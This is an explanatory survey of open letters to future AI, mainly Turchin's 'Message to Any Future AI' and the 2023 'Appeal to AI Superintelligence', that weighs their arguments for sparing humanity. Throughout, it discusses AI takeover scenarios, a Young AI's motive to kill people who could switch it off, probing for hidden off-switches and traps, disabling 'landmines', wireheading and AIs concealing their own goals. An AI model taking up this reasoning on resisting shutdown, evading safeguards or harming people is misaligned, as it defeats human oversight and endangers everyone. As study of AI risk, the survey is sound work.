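# Letters to Future AI That List Reasons to Spare Humanity

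## What these letters are and what they assume

Since 2017, a handful of researchers who worry about advanced AI have published open letters asking a future machine not to exterminate humanity and listing reasons why doing so would be a mistake by the machine's own standards. The first was Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), which Turchin began circulating in 2017 and kept revising. The other main letter is *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023), by the economist James D. Miller with Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller. The writers put their letters on the open web because they expect a capable AI to read what humans have written about AI, or because they hope the letters will end up in pretraining data, the large body of text from which a language model first learns.

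The writers know they are addressing a machine that may never exist, may not care what happens to them, and may know far more than they do. Turchin aims his text "first of all" at an unfriendly AI and tells a benevolent one to ignore it. He asks the AI to use the latest version he has authorized or, if he has died, one authorized by a "person X". He withholds this person's name for safety reasons but thinks the AI could work it out. In *Epistle to the Successor* (2025), a revision of the *Appeal*, Kanad Chakrabarti concedes that the AI probably already knows the arguments and can refute them. He apologizes for the processing power that the irrelevant ones will waste, and hopes that human readers will improve the arguments.

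Nobody offers the letters as a main defence. Turchin ranks messages to AI last, behind preventing or slowing its creation, solving the alignment problem, catching a treacherous system in the act and confining it. He estimates that publishing his text improves humanity's chances by on the order of 1 per cent.

### The indifferent reader

The writers mostly have in mind a paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI whose final goal has nothing to do with human welfare and which is capable enough to pursue that goal even if it harms us. In Turchin's version, someone asks the machine for a single paperclip. Without hating anyone, it makes many to be sure of success, turns the Earth and its inhabitants into paperclips, and then starts on the rest of the universe. Econlib (2016) published a list of premises by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, with replies by the economist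 Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky argued, and Caplan agreed without further comment, that every atom left in a human is one the machine could have used for paperclips.

Such a reader could be persuaded by an instrumental reason, but not by pleading, gratitude or talk of rights. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps achieve one's final goal, whatever that goal is. So the writers have to argue that a universe with humans in it will end up containing more paperclips, and Turchin makes that claim in his conclusion. The writers do not rely only on instrumental reasons, however. Turchin includes an emotional message, and Chakrabarti asks the machine to consider that science or mathematics may one day discover a universal morality.

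An instrumental argument also works only if its reader can still learn from it. A fully developed superintelligence would already have estimated how useful humans are, and a letter could hardly improve that estimate. Turchin therefore writes mainly for what he calls a Young AI, which is above human level but not yet superintelligent, short of time and still vulnerable.

### Four ideas behind the arguments

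The simulation argument, from a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that if advanced civilizations run many simulations of minds like ours, we are probably in one. Suppose later historians run a thousand simulations of the 2030s, and each feels just like the original from the inside. Someone who knows this and seems to be living in the 2030s should put the chance of being in base reality (the world that is not itself a simulation) at 1 in 1,001. An AI might also be in a testing simulation, which someone runs to see how it behaves, with consequences for the AI.

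Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, especially when the alternative is irreversible. Suppose a person clearing a dead relative's attic finds a box of papers in a language nobody in the family reads. Storing the box takes up a little shelf space. Burning it frees the space but can't be undone, even if the papers were a deed. Turchin and his successors ask the AI to preserve humanity for the same reason.

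Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. For example, identical twins might be held in separate cells, each with a button that costs whoever presses it a dollar and gives the other twin a hundred. Neither can see, thank or punish the other, but each knows that the other reasons the same way. Each therefore expects their decisions to match, so both press. Not everyone accepts this reasoning. An agent that counts only what its own button causes will not press, because pressing would only lose it a dollar.

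Pascal's wager reasoning means acting on a very small probability because the stakes are very large. Blaise Pascal used it to argue for belief in God, which requires little and might bring an infinite reward. Turchin similarly argues to the machine that using a millionth of its resources on humans is worthwhile if this raises its chance of survival by more than a millionth. The standard objection is that one can usually invent an equally unlikely possibility that supports the opposite choice, such as a god who punishes belief.

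### Rolf Nelson's promise

The simulation passages in the letters go back to a proposal by Rolf Nelson, "How to Deter a Rogue AI by Using Your First-mover Advantage", which he posted in 2007 to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. He developed it that autumn in a series of blog posts ending with *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007).

Nelson imagines two futures. In one, humans build a friendly AI. In the other, a rogue AI appears, say in 2040, and is able to destroy humanity. In 2007, when nobody knows which future is coming, Nelson publicly promises that the friendly AI, if it arrives, will build a copy of the rogue AI that might have arisen instead, place the copy in a simulated world and watch what it does. If the copy destroys the simulated humans, the friendly AI will switch it off.

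In the other future, the rogue AI is real and no friendly AI exists to stop it. It has read the promise and observes exactly what the copy would observe, so it cannot tell whether it is the real AI or the copy. If it gives up little by sparing humans and would lose everything in a shutdown, it does better to spare them. The humans in that future have no power over the AI, so their survival depends entirely on its doubt about which one it is.

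On 21 October 2007 Nelson put numbers on the idea. His rogue is a variant of AIXI-tl, an idealized agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which cares only about its reward. Alice can build a friendly AI. Bob will try and will build the rogue by mistake. A coin toss decides which of them goes ahead. Beforehand Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will create the rogue inside a simulation, feed it the observations it would have had if Bob had won, and shut it off unless it leaves people reasonable freedom to live as they like. A ruthless takeover then earns the rogue 1 if Bob won and 0 if Alice won. A takeover that respects the inhabitants earns 0.999 either way. Let *p* be the probability, in the rogue's estimate, that Alice won. Ruthlessness is worth 1 − *p* on average, so restraint pays whenever

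1 − *p* < 0.999, that is, whenever *p* > 0.001.

The size of *p* depends on how the agent forms beliefs. This agent weights each account of the world by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and each extra binary digit halves the weight. The programs for the two accounts are nearly the same length, since the accounts differ mainly in whether the agent is the first powerful AI or the second. Restraint is the better choice as long as the program for the simulated account is no more than about ten digits longer, because ten halvings reduce a weight to roughly a thousandth.

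The friendly AI must be able to compute the rogue's surroundings, and the rogue must be able to predict the friendly AI, because this particular agent counts any future it cannot compute as zero reward forever. The set-up also relies on a reward that a simulator can really give or withhold. In the LessWrong forum thread *How to deter a rogue AI*, one reader objected that a paperclip maximizer might not count simulated paperclips as paperclips, in which case it has nothing to lose in the simulation and may as well act as if its world were real. Another agreed and said the scheme needs an AI with a goal it can finish, such as a particular calculation. That is awkward for the later letters, which are typically addressed to a paperclip maximizer.

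Nelson called the scheme a "possible" and "last" line of defence, and his *Things that could go wrong* (2007) lists ways it might fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Programmers sure of their own reality might build that certainty into it as an axiom. It might make a large number of simulated copies of itself, or have a goal that refers explicitly to things outside any simulation. A commenter, Michael Vassar, added that humans who survived might be unable to keep the promise. Nelson thought the scheme unlikely to succeed but perhaps worth pursuing given the stakes. He admitted that such an argument would never change his own behaviour or his readers', but asked whether it might change a machine's.

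Late that December, Nelson came across a human precedent in a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. In it, Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, with exactly the same experiences, and will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, but admitted he was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion. Nelson guessed that Elga, in Dr. Evil's position, would risk refusing.

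He went further with the Open Promise, which has no stated content. After superhuman AI arrives, its signatories would ask a friendly AI to pick the best promise they could have made beforehand, and then keep it. Keeping it should take no more than about 0.00001 of their resources, and the public commitment should raise humanity's expected utility by at least the same fraction, for instance by cutting the risk of destruction from 50 per cent to below 49.9995 per cent. A rogue AI capable enough to threaten humanity could presumably work out what the promise would be.

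Turchin calls Nelson's attempt the most explicit before his own, but says its weak point is credibility. The rogue AI may doubt that Nelson will have a friendly AI in 2050, that such an AI could model it, or that anyone will ever build one. Turchin's expanded version tries to do without Nelson's friendly AI.

### Hall, Miller and Bostrom

J. Storrs Hall, who works on AI and nanotechnology, wrote the preface to his book *Beyond AI* as an open letter to future AIs. (Later letters date the book to 2009, but Peter (2007) reviewed it on the Bayesian Investor blog that September.) In the passage Turchin quotes, Hall asks the machines not to discard the "clunky, preliminary, primitive consciences" that people have given them before studying the problem a conscience is meant to solve. Turchin takes that problem to be cooperation, since an AI with a conscience will find it easier to work with other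 AIs. This is an instrumental reason to keep a conscience, and it involves no threat. But Hall is writing to machines that already have a conscience of sorts, which are much easier to persuade than a paperclip maximizer. He is also hopeful about them, and in a later chapter, *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, he expects AIs to outgrow humans morally as well as intellectually.

James D. Miller discussed the simulation idea in *Singularity Rising* (2012, pp. 45–46), eleven years before he co-wrote the *Appeal*. In his account, the message is a plain-English note inside the AI's own code, with instructions for the AI to make itself friendly to humanity, then build a lesser AI, give it the same note and leave it unsure whether its world is real. If the lesser AI becomes friendly, its maker releases it into the real world; otherwise, its maker terminates it. Any AI reading the note might be the lesser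 one. A programmer who could make an AI obey such a note would not need it, so the plan depends on the text persuading the AI. Miller called the idea a long shot.

Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, suggests that programmers who cannot work out how to give an AI good values might instead give it a desire that makes it defer to superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, some of which may have values close to ours. For example, our AI might want a "cookie", a small object such as a particular one-megabyte file, to exist in every region of the universe, including those it can never reach. Alien AIs could make cookies using very few resources, and in exchange our AI would give them some say over what it does here. This is an acausal trade because no signal passes between them.

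Bostrom writes the AI's utility as U = U₁(1 + γU₂), where U₁ stands for paperclips, U₂ for the share of alien AIs that make the cookie, and γ for the weight on cookies, here 0.1. He calculates that an AI controlling 10¹¹ galaxies would give up 10⁹ of them to raise U₂ by one percentage point. He then assumes that the aliens capture 1 per cent of that gain, that 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry 1 per cent of the weight in their decisions. On these assumptions, humans would get a thousand galaxies. The formula actually gives a tenth of that, because raising U₂ by one percentage point raises U by 0.1 per cent, which is worth 10⁸ galaxies and leaves humans with a hundred. The corrected figure still clearly supports his point that a little motivation can have a large effect.

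Bostrom's proposal is aimed at these hypothetical AIs elsewhere, but he sends no message to them or to ours. He also doesn't count on persuasion, because he suspects that an ordinary paperclip maximizer might see no benefit in acausal trade. It might value only the paperclips it makes itself, and it might discount simulations and other far-fetched scenarios. So he wants programmers to install the taste for cookies from the start. The letter writers want a similar concession from a machine that nobody has prepared to grant one.

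### The letters by date

- **November 2017.** Turchin's message appears on the Russian site Proza.ru on 9 November, under the title Turchin's *Послание будущему искусственному интеллекту* (2017), "Message to Future Artificial Intelligence".
- **September 2021.** Turchin issues version 0.79 of *Message to Any Future AI*, the version that the later letters cite.
- **March 2023.** Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and Miller publish *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* on LessWrong.
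- **April and May 2025.** Chakrabarti revises the *Appeal* as *Epistle to the Successor*, dating the text 23 April and adding a note on 14 May that its location is temporary.

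## Turchin's "Message to Any Future AI", 2017 to 2021

Turchin, a Russian transhumanist at the Foundation Science for Life Extension, entered version 0.7 of his message, dated 25 November 2017, for an AI alignment prize. Version 0.79, from September 2021, has the same five kinds of message, and he still puts the number of arguments at around 40, although he had added several. The new material includes a stronger argument about hidden off-switches, a comparison with how people treat animals, and the emotional message, a single sentence asking the AI not to kill us. He also added a threat that, if the AI turned out to be unfriendly, humanity could push an asteroid as heavy as all human bodies combined, about a billion tonnes, into the Sun, where the AI could not use it. He admits it is not clear how to do this in practice.

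### Why he writes to a Young AI

In 2017 Turchin expected that AI that could follow simple human language would appear between 2022 and 2024 and speed up further progress. (OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.) He doubted that anyone would have a proven theory of AI safety by 2022, let alone one that every team building AI had accepted.

He also worried about what such an AI would read. Books and papers on AI risk describe how a machine might trick its owners into releasing it, copy itself across the internet and build its own infrastructure. An immature AI could mistake these warnings for instructions, or for a description of how AIs normally behave. Turchin lists other ideas it might take too literally, including that the first AI must stop all the others, that human consciousness is an illusion and that God certainly does not exist. He wants the AI to find a text early on that counters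 these influences.

A mature paperclip maximizer would want our atoms, but would care less about them as it spread through space. A Young AI has a stronger motive to kill, because people might switch it off. Turchin estimates that it would lose a billion times more by being switched off than by doing without the atoms. It is also racing other AIs and does not yet understand the world well. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger claim more generally that different types of catastrophe dominate at each level of an AI's power.

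Lack of time is also why Turchin spells out arguments that a clever AI could find for itself. He spent about a year on them, so an AI thinking a hundred times faster would need several days, which it might not have. He told a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum that he would not mind if an AI found the arguments without his help.

Turchin ranks messages last among the safeguards because he expects them to be the least likely to work, but they require almost no resources. He puts the chance that this message, or a more sophisticated one, would make an unsafe AI safer at around 1 per cent, but does not derive the figure. He also estimates that publication improves humanity's chances of survival by about 1 per cent. The two estimates are not quite the same, because a message can help only if an unsafe AI appears. If the chance of that were one in two, a message that worked 1 per cent of the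 time would add at most half a percentage point to humanity's chances of survival.

Turchin expects messages to fail with many kinds of AI. Some systems are not agents, such as an automated economy that keeps growing without regard to people. Others may be too stupid to follow the arguments, or their designers may have taught them to ignore anything resembling Pascal's wager. Two AIs at war with each other would probably not listen either, except perhaps to his advice to cooperate.

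Turchin also does not expect the message to influence an AI that wrongly believes itself benevolent, such as one that tries to make everybody smile. His disclaimer tells an AI to ignore the message if it is benevolent and knows it, so an AI that misjudged itself would skip the arguments it most needed. In proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021), the physicist Stephen Holler objected that most people would call themselves benevolent even if they had done bad things, and that the disclaimer assumes a program can judge its own benevolence.

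### Goals, off-switches and timing

Turchin uses what he calls explanation messages to try to show a Young AI that it will do better by its own standards if it obeys people, lets them correct it and does not resist being switched off. He also advises it to improve itself slowly, because a radically new version might have the wrong goals, so the AI would face the same alignment problem as its makers did.

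One of Turchin's arguments is that every AI gets its goals from humans, who may have specified them wrongly, so the AI may be pursuing the wrong goal. Only its creators know the right one, and if it kills them, it will never find out. Turchin concludes that the AI should work with its creators on a correct, machine-readable version of the goal and look for ways to extend their lives. It should not tamper with their minds, because that might damage their understanding of what they wanted. It should also let them switch it off, because they would probably restart it with better goals.

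This would persuade an AI built to do what its makers intended and to treat its stated goal as an imperfect guide to that. Turchin suggests that an AI with an unlimited goal should check whether its makers meant a limited one, such as making a single paperclip. A paperclip maximizer would be harder to persuade, because it could know what its makers meant without sharing their goal. If it asked and they corrected it, it would lose almost all the paperclips it could otherwise make, so it has good reason not to ask.

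Turchin also tries to console the AI about being switched off. He argues that under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so copies of the AI will carry on elsewhere. One reader asked whether the same argument would make it all right to kill humans.

Another argument is that the AI may contain an off-switch it doesn't know about. Turchin proposes that developers publicly commit to building secret triggers into some AIs, which would shut a system down at its first thought of betrayal. The triggers would be part of the code, so an AI that escaped would still carry them. To find out whether it had one, an AI would have to start thinking about disobedience or searching its own code, and either might set the trigger off. Even an AI without a trigger couldn't know that checking was safe, so an AI that values its survival should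 do neither.

Turchin admits that the argument suits an AI that is "rather clueless" about disobedience and has hardly thought about it. But reading the argument makes the AI think about disobedience, and if it is still running when it finishes reading, it has learned that this much thinking is safe. Turchin also says he is writing to an AI that humans no longer control, and such an AI has probably survived worse thoughts already. The commitment might still deter an AI that had not yet rebelled, but only if it believed that developers could build a trigger that detects thoughts.

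Version 0.79 adds an argument about timing. A Young AI may want to kill people because they could destroy it, but it also needs them to run the power stations that supply its computers. It can do without them only once it has moved to an independent base, which Turchin imagines as a cloud of tiny robots somewhere in the ocean. By then, he argues, even nuclear weapons could not destroy it, so it would have no reason to kill everyone, while doing so before the move would shut it down too. He thinks any period when the AI could survive without people but they could still destroy it would be very short and probably would not exist.

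This assumes that the AI goes more or less straight from ordinary computers to microscopic robots. An AI with larger robots to run its power stations and chip factories could manage without people while its data centres were still easy to bomb. It would have a motive to strike first during that period, which could last for years.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected more generally that Turchin wants to survive and would argue for sparing humanity whether or not it was in the AI's interest, so the AI should treat his arguments as weak evidence. Turchin replied that his motive makes some statements more credible. If he offers ten paperclips in return for his life, his wish to live is a reason to think he will hand them over. The reader answered that he might be bargaining in bad faith. Turchin then said that a strong interest in one outcome can help a person find good arguments,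 and that it's better to analyse an argument before discounting it. That is a fair answer where the AI can check each step, but it doesn't help with claims that the AI has to take on trust, such as the existence of secret triggers.

### Easter eggs and landmines

An Easter egg is a hidden message or feature in software. Turchin borrows the term for messages that make an AI doubt its picture of reality. In the main one, he suggests that the AI is in a testing simulation and presents his own text as a possible hint from whoever runs it. In the others, he asks the AI to take seriously some ideas that most scientists would dismiss.

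Several of Turchin's reasons concern human consciousness. In one minority interpretation of quantum mechanics, physical events become definite only when a conscious being observes them. If that is right, and the AI is not conscious, the universe might cease to exist in its present form when the last human dies. Turchin also suggests that a universe in which nobody has experiences would be possible but not actual. He argues that the AI should keep all humans because it can't tell which of them are conscious, and that at least some should remain biological in case digital copies are not conscious. He adds that people may have souls, influence chance events or be in touch with invisible spirits, and that the AI would need living humans to investigate these possibilities.

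He gives none of these claims about consciousness a probability above 0.001, but says that this is enough. On his own figures it is more than enough, since he asks for only a millionth of the AI's resources. But the standard objection to Pascal's wager applies here, because a similar claim could give the AI a reason to get rid of observers. Turchin cites a 2008 paper by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and James Dent, which he reads as suggesting that conscious observation hastens the universe's decay into a different state, which would destroy everything in it. He replies that we are still here, so this effect must be slow, whereas the effect of losing the last observer might be fast. But he has no evidence about the speed of the second effect, since nobody has observed it.

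Turchin treats God in the same way. He thinks it rational to give a probability of about 1 per cent to an all-powerful God who is beyond rational knowledge, though he says he is not professing belief, and he recommends that the AI read the theological literature before deciding. He gives less than 1 per cent to the hypothesis that UFOs involve aliens, but argues that if aliens are watching the Earth as a kind of zoo, they may punish an AI that harms its inhabitants. He notes that people who claim to have met aliens always report being told not to destroy the Earth. He knows that all this may look "extremely crazy" to a human reader, and it may make the AI trust his better arguments less.

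What Turchin calls philosophical landmines are problems that he hopes will make an unfriendly AI stop for good. An Easter egg might make the AI behave better, while a landmine could only disable it, or serve as a threat. He tells a benevolent AI not to read this part and advises any other to adopt his earlier recommendations first. The list has 16 entries and ends with "42", the answer to the ultimate question in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Some entries are old questions, such as why anything exists at all. Others attack the AI's motivation:

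- If everything possible exists somewhere, the total amount of value may be fixed, and nothing the AI does will change it.
- An AI that wants a high score could rewrite its code to register the maximum and stop there.
- No final goal serves any further goal, so there is no real need for paperclips.

One entry is a question to the AI about which thought would stop it immediately. *Message to an unfriendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tech in Japan's translation of a shorter version signed by Turchin, adds that people should keep some landmines secret, in places where only an escaped AI would find them.

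Holler told proto.life that an AI would presumably want to go on growing and would not commit suicide, whatever the argument. An AI also doesn't have to finish every problem it starts. It could have a time limit, as ordinary programs do, and spend a few seconds on the question of why anything exists before going back to making paperclips. A Russian reader, whose comment Turchin appended to version 0.79, suggested that the AI could also protect itself by showing new material to an isolated copy and deleting the copy if the material did any harm.

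### What humans are worth and what they cost

Turchin also proposes a deal in which people build the AI and it repays them with benevolence. His remaining arguments are that humans might be useful. The AI may want to simulate human history to learn what kinds of alien AI it is likely to meet, which would be harder if it had killed everyone early. It could keep people to sell to aliens or to a benevolent AI. It could also use their brains as computers or have them sort rubbish, although he concedes that tiny machines might do that more efficiently.

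These uses may not be worth much, so he tries to show that keeping people alive costs even less. He takes the International Space Station to weigh 300 tonnes and house six people, which is 50 tonnes each, and assumes that an AI could manage with 10. For a population of roughly 8 billion this comes to 80 billion tonnes, which he rounds up to 100 billion, or 10¹¹. The Earth weighs 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, and he counts it as half of the easily available solid matter in the inner Solar System. The share of that matter needed to house everyone is therefore

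10¹¹ ÷ (1.2 × 10²²) ≈ 1 in 120 billion.

Turchin puts the share of resources needed to house everyone at less than 1 in 100 billion (10⁻¹¹). He asks the AI to devote a millionth of its resources to benevolence, which is 100,000 times as much. (In the proposed deal he asks for at least a thousandth.) A millionth of the same solid matter would give each person about 1.5 million tonnes instead of ten. If the AI later controlled the whole galaxy, a millionth of the galaxy's energy would equal the output of 100,000 stars. Turchin is optimistic about space stations, but even at the full 50 tonnes per person, housing everyone would take only about 1 part in 30 billion, still far less than a millionth.

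This calculation gives the value of a habitat, though Turchin calls it "the price of the humans' atoms". The atoms in human bodies are worth even less. The shorter version on Tech in Japan puts their mass at 10¹² kilograms and their value to the AI at 10⁻¹² of everything it could achieve. The masses he uses there give about 10⁻¹³, so he overstates the atoms' value roughly tenfold, which weakens his argument for sparing humans.

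All these figures measure matter, on the assumption that twice as much matter makes twice as many paperclips. A Young AI does not yet control the inner Solar System. It doesn't need to build a space station to spare people, since they already live on Earth, but it has to consider time and safety. Turchin grants that human bodies could be worth more at this stage, as a convenient source of fuel and building material, and he relies on the simulation argument to outweigh that added value.

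One reader tried to estimate how much an AI would lose by delaying its expansion into space to spare people. The reader thought the quickest way into space might be to launch a shell of thin solar cells from the Earth to surround the Sun, which would boil the oceans. An AI that wanted to spare people could instead send fast probes to the asteroids and build the shell there. The reader guessed that this would take about a month longer and that, because stars are burning out and galaxies are moving apart, the AI would lose about one part in 10 billion of its potential. That is ten times the loss from the habitat but 10,000 times less than the millionth Turchin asks for. However, the AI could lose far more in a month if a rival AI was close behind, and Turchin himself says that every day may count in such a race.

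The largest omission is the Earth. People could live in the habitat after the AI had taken the planet apart, and Turchin accepts that even a benevolent AI might do this if it were in a hurry to surround the Sun with machinery. Leaving the Earth alone would mean giving up half of the solid matter in his calculation. The planet would fit within a one-millionth share only once the AI controlled as much matter as a million Earths, or about three Suns, and so had spread well beyond the Solar System. Turchin still recommends keeping the Earth because its gravity makes it harder to mine than the asteroids and it may hold information found nowhere else.

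The calculation also gives the AI no reason to save everyone. By Turchin's estimate, a small group would need several thousand tonnes at most, and a few milligrams of advanced computing material could store the information about humanity. If the AI decides to kill us, he asks it to wait as long as possible, do it painlessly, and freeze or scan people's brains so it can bring them back. He would also like it to leave our survival to a quantum random generator with a very small chance of sparing us. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, humanity would then survive in a few branches.

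### Benevolence without a definition

Turchin asks the AI to be benevolent but declines to define benevolence, because he thinks any definition would contain mistakes and an AI that followed it exactly could cause a catastrophe. His main example is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people were wiser and had longer to think. Turchin objects that the proposal assumes that human values can merge into one set and that the values of animals and aliens do not matter. He would rather let a superintelligence work out for itself what benevolence means.

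In case the AI finds this too difficult, he offers hints about "minimal benevolence", which he says are not rules. The AI should prevent human death, extinction and unbearable suffering, and make it possible to cure ageing and disease. Within those limits, people should be free to do what they like, and the AI should not rewrite their minds against their will. Most people now alive, and other superintelligent AIs, should agree that the result is acceptable. He describes this result as the present world without its worst features, and asks the AI not to look for loopholes.

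The hints do not fit together very well. A world without death would be a radical change, although Turchin says he wants only a slight improvement. Since freedom comes second to preventing death, an AI could also use the list to justify banning mountaineering. He acknowledges that the list could have unforeseen consequences of this kind.

In version 0.79, Turchin argues that benevolence is safer as a means than as a final goal. If programmers make a flawed definition of benevolence the AI's final goal, the AI will be stuck with the flaws. A paperclip maximizer that has decided benevolence is useful can keep learning what real benevolence involves. But it needs only enough benevolence to satisfy whoever might be watching. Turchin says elsewhere in the text that benevolence shown for practical reasons will stop as soon as nobody can check, and he hopes for something closer to unconditional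 love, which an instrumental reason can't supply.

### Turchin's claims about himself

Near the end, Turchin considers how someone might misuse the method. An AI has to give at least a small probability to almost any claim, so a person could try to control it by claiming special powers. To stop others from doing this for selfish ends, he makes the claim first. He writes that to keep Russian hackers from meddling with a future AI, "I have to become such a Russian hacker". He says he is sure of his good intentions towards humanity and sees nobody else who qualifies.

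He then declares that at least one of the following is true:

- He is the only playing character in this simulation.
- He is a messenger from its owners.
- He is the only source of the consciousness that keeps the universe in existence.
- He has a hidden part of the message.
- Miracles are possible and he knows how to perform them.
- All other future "simulation prophets" are frauds.

He commits himself to only one of these, so having some unpublished notes would be enough to make the declaration true. He goes further by claiming that he can give any AI infinite utility if it spends part of its resources on benevolence, and infinite negative utility if it doesn't. He also says he knows a secret that would help most unfriendly AIs achieve their goals, and that the AI can learn it only by scanning his brain, running the copy and asking him. He will cooperate only if he is alive in a world that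 a benevolent AI has made. If he has died by then, the AI should resurrect him.

Going first gives Turchin little protection, because a later impostor could copy his list, call him a fraud in it and offer the AI exactly as much evidence. Turchin has also explained why he is making the claims, and he would have the same reason to make them if they were all false.

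## The 2023 "Appeal to AI Superintelligence" and its 2025 revision

*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* appeared on LessWrong on 18 March 2023. Its authors are James D. Miller, an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts; Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden; Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville; and Alexander F. Miller, who was then about to finish a computer science degree at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

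They expect the AI to encounter the letter before it is powerful enough to destroy humanity. They can't predict its utility function (its measure of how good each outcome is), what rivals it will have or how it will make decisions, so they offer many separate arguments and accept that some will be irrelevant. They are also writing for people, and explain more than a superintelligence would need, hoping to attract talented humans who can improve the arguments. In the comments they asked for feedback and encouraged readers to share copies, which might end up in the training data of future AIs.

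The letter has 15 short sections. The first two are about option value and markets, which the AI might want to preserve in case it ever has to trade with equals. The authors then try to make the AI doubt its goals and its situation, since it may be in a trap or a simulation. Four sections are about other agents: aliens, a hidden AI with human values, humans in other branches of the quantum multiverse, and agents the AI will create. Three more are about morality and sentience. At the end, the authors ask the AI to negotiate, remind it that sparing humans would take few resources, and invite it to improve their case.

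### The hidden trap

The "Appeal to AI Superintelligence" warns the AI that someone may have hidden code inside it that will harm it if it acts against humans. The authors say they have not written such code, but other people may have, and may have misled the AI into thinking that it can kill everyone safely. Artists and scholars have produced a great deal of work about machines that turn on their makers, and most of the AI's makers will know some of it. The authors admit that humanity may still have been foolish enough to build the AI without safeguards. But they argue that a few people are clever and far-sighted, so the AI should assign at least a small probability to a seemingly safe attack being unsafe.

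They compare this to a feigned retreat, in which soldiers pretend to flee in confusion to lure the enemy into a reckless attack. They also ask the AI to imagine that one of its makers is as talented as John von Neumann. Von Neumann was a founder of game theory and also predicted a technological singularity, a point at which progress becomes too fast for human affairs to continue as before. They tell the AI not to dismiss this as "mere coincidence".

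Turchin's hidden off-switch would trigger at the mere thought of betrayal, but the trap in the *Appeal* triggers only if the AI attacks. The AI therefore can't learn whether the trap exists just by thinking about it, which makes this version harder to dismiss.

The feigned retreat adds less to the argument than it seems to. Suppose an AI puts the chance of a trap at 1 in 1,000 and then notices that its makers look careless. If people who had set a trap would always look careless, and people who hadn't would look careless nine times out of ten, the AI should raise its estimate only to about 1 in 900. It could also study its own code, or build a successor with new code, and attack once it was confident there was no trap. The argument therefore gives an AI a stronger reason to wait than to spare people permanently.

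Alex Beyman wrote a hostile reply on LessWrong that borrows the title *An appeal to AI superintelligence* but gives reasons not to preserve most of humanity. He calls the trap and the simulation "religion, targeted at AI". He argues that an AI that wants to be free has to take the risk, because giving in to the threat guarantees that it remains a captive. But an AI can spare people without obeying them, so one that has already escaped their control can leave them alone and stay free.

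### The AI's true goals

The appeal suggests that the AI may be wrong about what it wants. One possible cause is mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own, which may differ from the one its trainers intended. For example, a robot trained in mazes where the exit is always a green door might learn to look for green doors instead of exits. The appeal says that an AI might not notice that something like this had happened to it. It argues that since humans made the AI, it should suspect a mistake if its goals seem to require exterminating them.

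In the example, though, the robot's real goal is now green doors, so learning what its trainers intended would give it no reason to prefer exits. The argument works only if the AI misunderstands its own goal, perhaps by believing it wants paperclips when it wants something else. Even then, the real goal could be worse for people than paperclips. The only reason given for optimism is the AI's human origins, which may make it somewhat more likely that the real goal has a place for humans.

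An AI might also have deliberately hidden its goals from itself. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström had argued in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) that an AI might change its own goals to get better at bargaining, making promises and threats, and resisting blackmail. The *Appeal* gives the comic example of an AI that hates seeing the text "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string that had recently become known for making language models behave strangely. An enemy could blackmail the AI by threatening to display the text. To prevent this, the AI might delete the fact of its hatred from its code, and would then no longer know about it.

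Affection for people could be a similar weakness, because an enemy could take them hostage. An AI that cared about humanity might have deleted that fact too, and if it then killed everyone, it would be doing something terrible by its own standards. The appeal doesn't spell out this step, but its argument needs something like it. It also needs to explain why the AI left itself unprotected. An AI clever enough to hide its affection would foresee the danger and could leave itself an instruction not to kill people, perhaps with a false reason attached. If it finds no such instruction, it has some evidence that it never cared.

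The Appeal asks the AI not to annihilate us until it is "extremely confident" that it fully understands itself. Beyman accepts this as a good reason not to kill every human, but not as a reason to keep billions of them. The argument is also mainly a reason to wait, since it doesn't show that humans could help the AI understand itself.

In a later letter, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, James Miller and Turchin address an AI that they suspect of simulating our world. They argue that any mind can have faults it can't detect itself. Researchers made the Go program AlphaZero blunder by adding one or two meaningless stones to the board. One of the two writers felt mentally normal after a stroke but asked relatives to watch for subtle lapses. Humans might watch for such lapses in the AI, which gives it a reason to keep people who are able to speak up.

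The *Appeal*'s section on true goals ends with wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own measure of success. If a variable called X in the AI's program represents its goal, the *Appeal* suggests that the AI set X to infinity, declare victory and shut down. This seems inconsistent with the advice that the AI find out what it really wants, because an AI that really wanted paperclips would know that changing X doesn't make any.

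### Agents the AI will create

The argument about created agents applies even to an AI with no rivals. If it spreads through space, it will have to rely on other agents, and it can't fully control them from a distance because no signal travels faster than light. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest other star. A distant agent might develop different goals and become strong enough to attack its maker. The authors argue that by sparing humanity, the AI would help to create a stable pattern in which agents do not eliminate their creators, so it would have less to fear from its own creations.

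Turchin had made similar arguments. He says an AI that builds another AI must give it a cooperative way of making decisions, and that the best method is to use one itself and show that it does. He also expects a "parent" AI to test each "child" in a simulation and probably switch off any that are not benevolent towards their creators. He told proto.life that families work in a similar way, with parents caring for their children, who later care for their own children.

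It is not clear why a distant agent that has different goals, and could gain by destroying its maker, would hold back just because its maker once spared somebody else. The argument is stronger for agents that reason in the same way, like the twins in separate cells. If an AI of this kind decides to kill its makers, it learns that its own creations would probably make the same decision in its place. But the appeal warns about agents that have drifted away from their maker, and the further they drift, the less the AI can infer about them from its own decisions.

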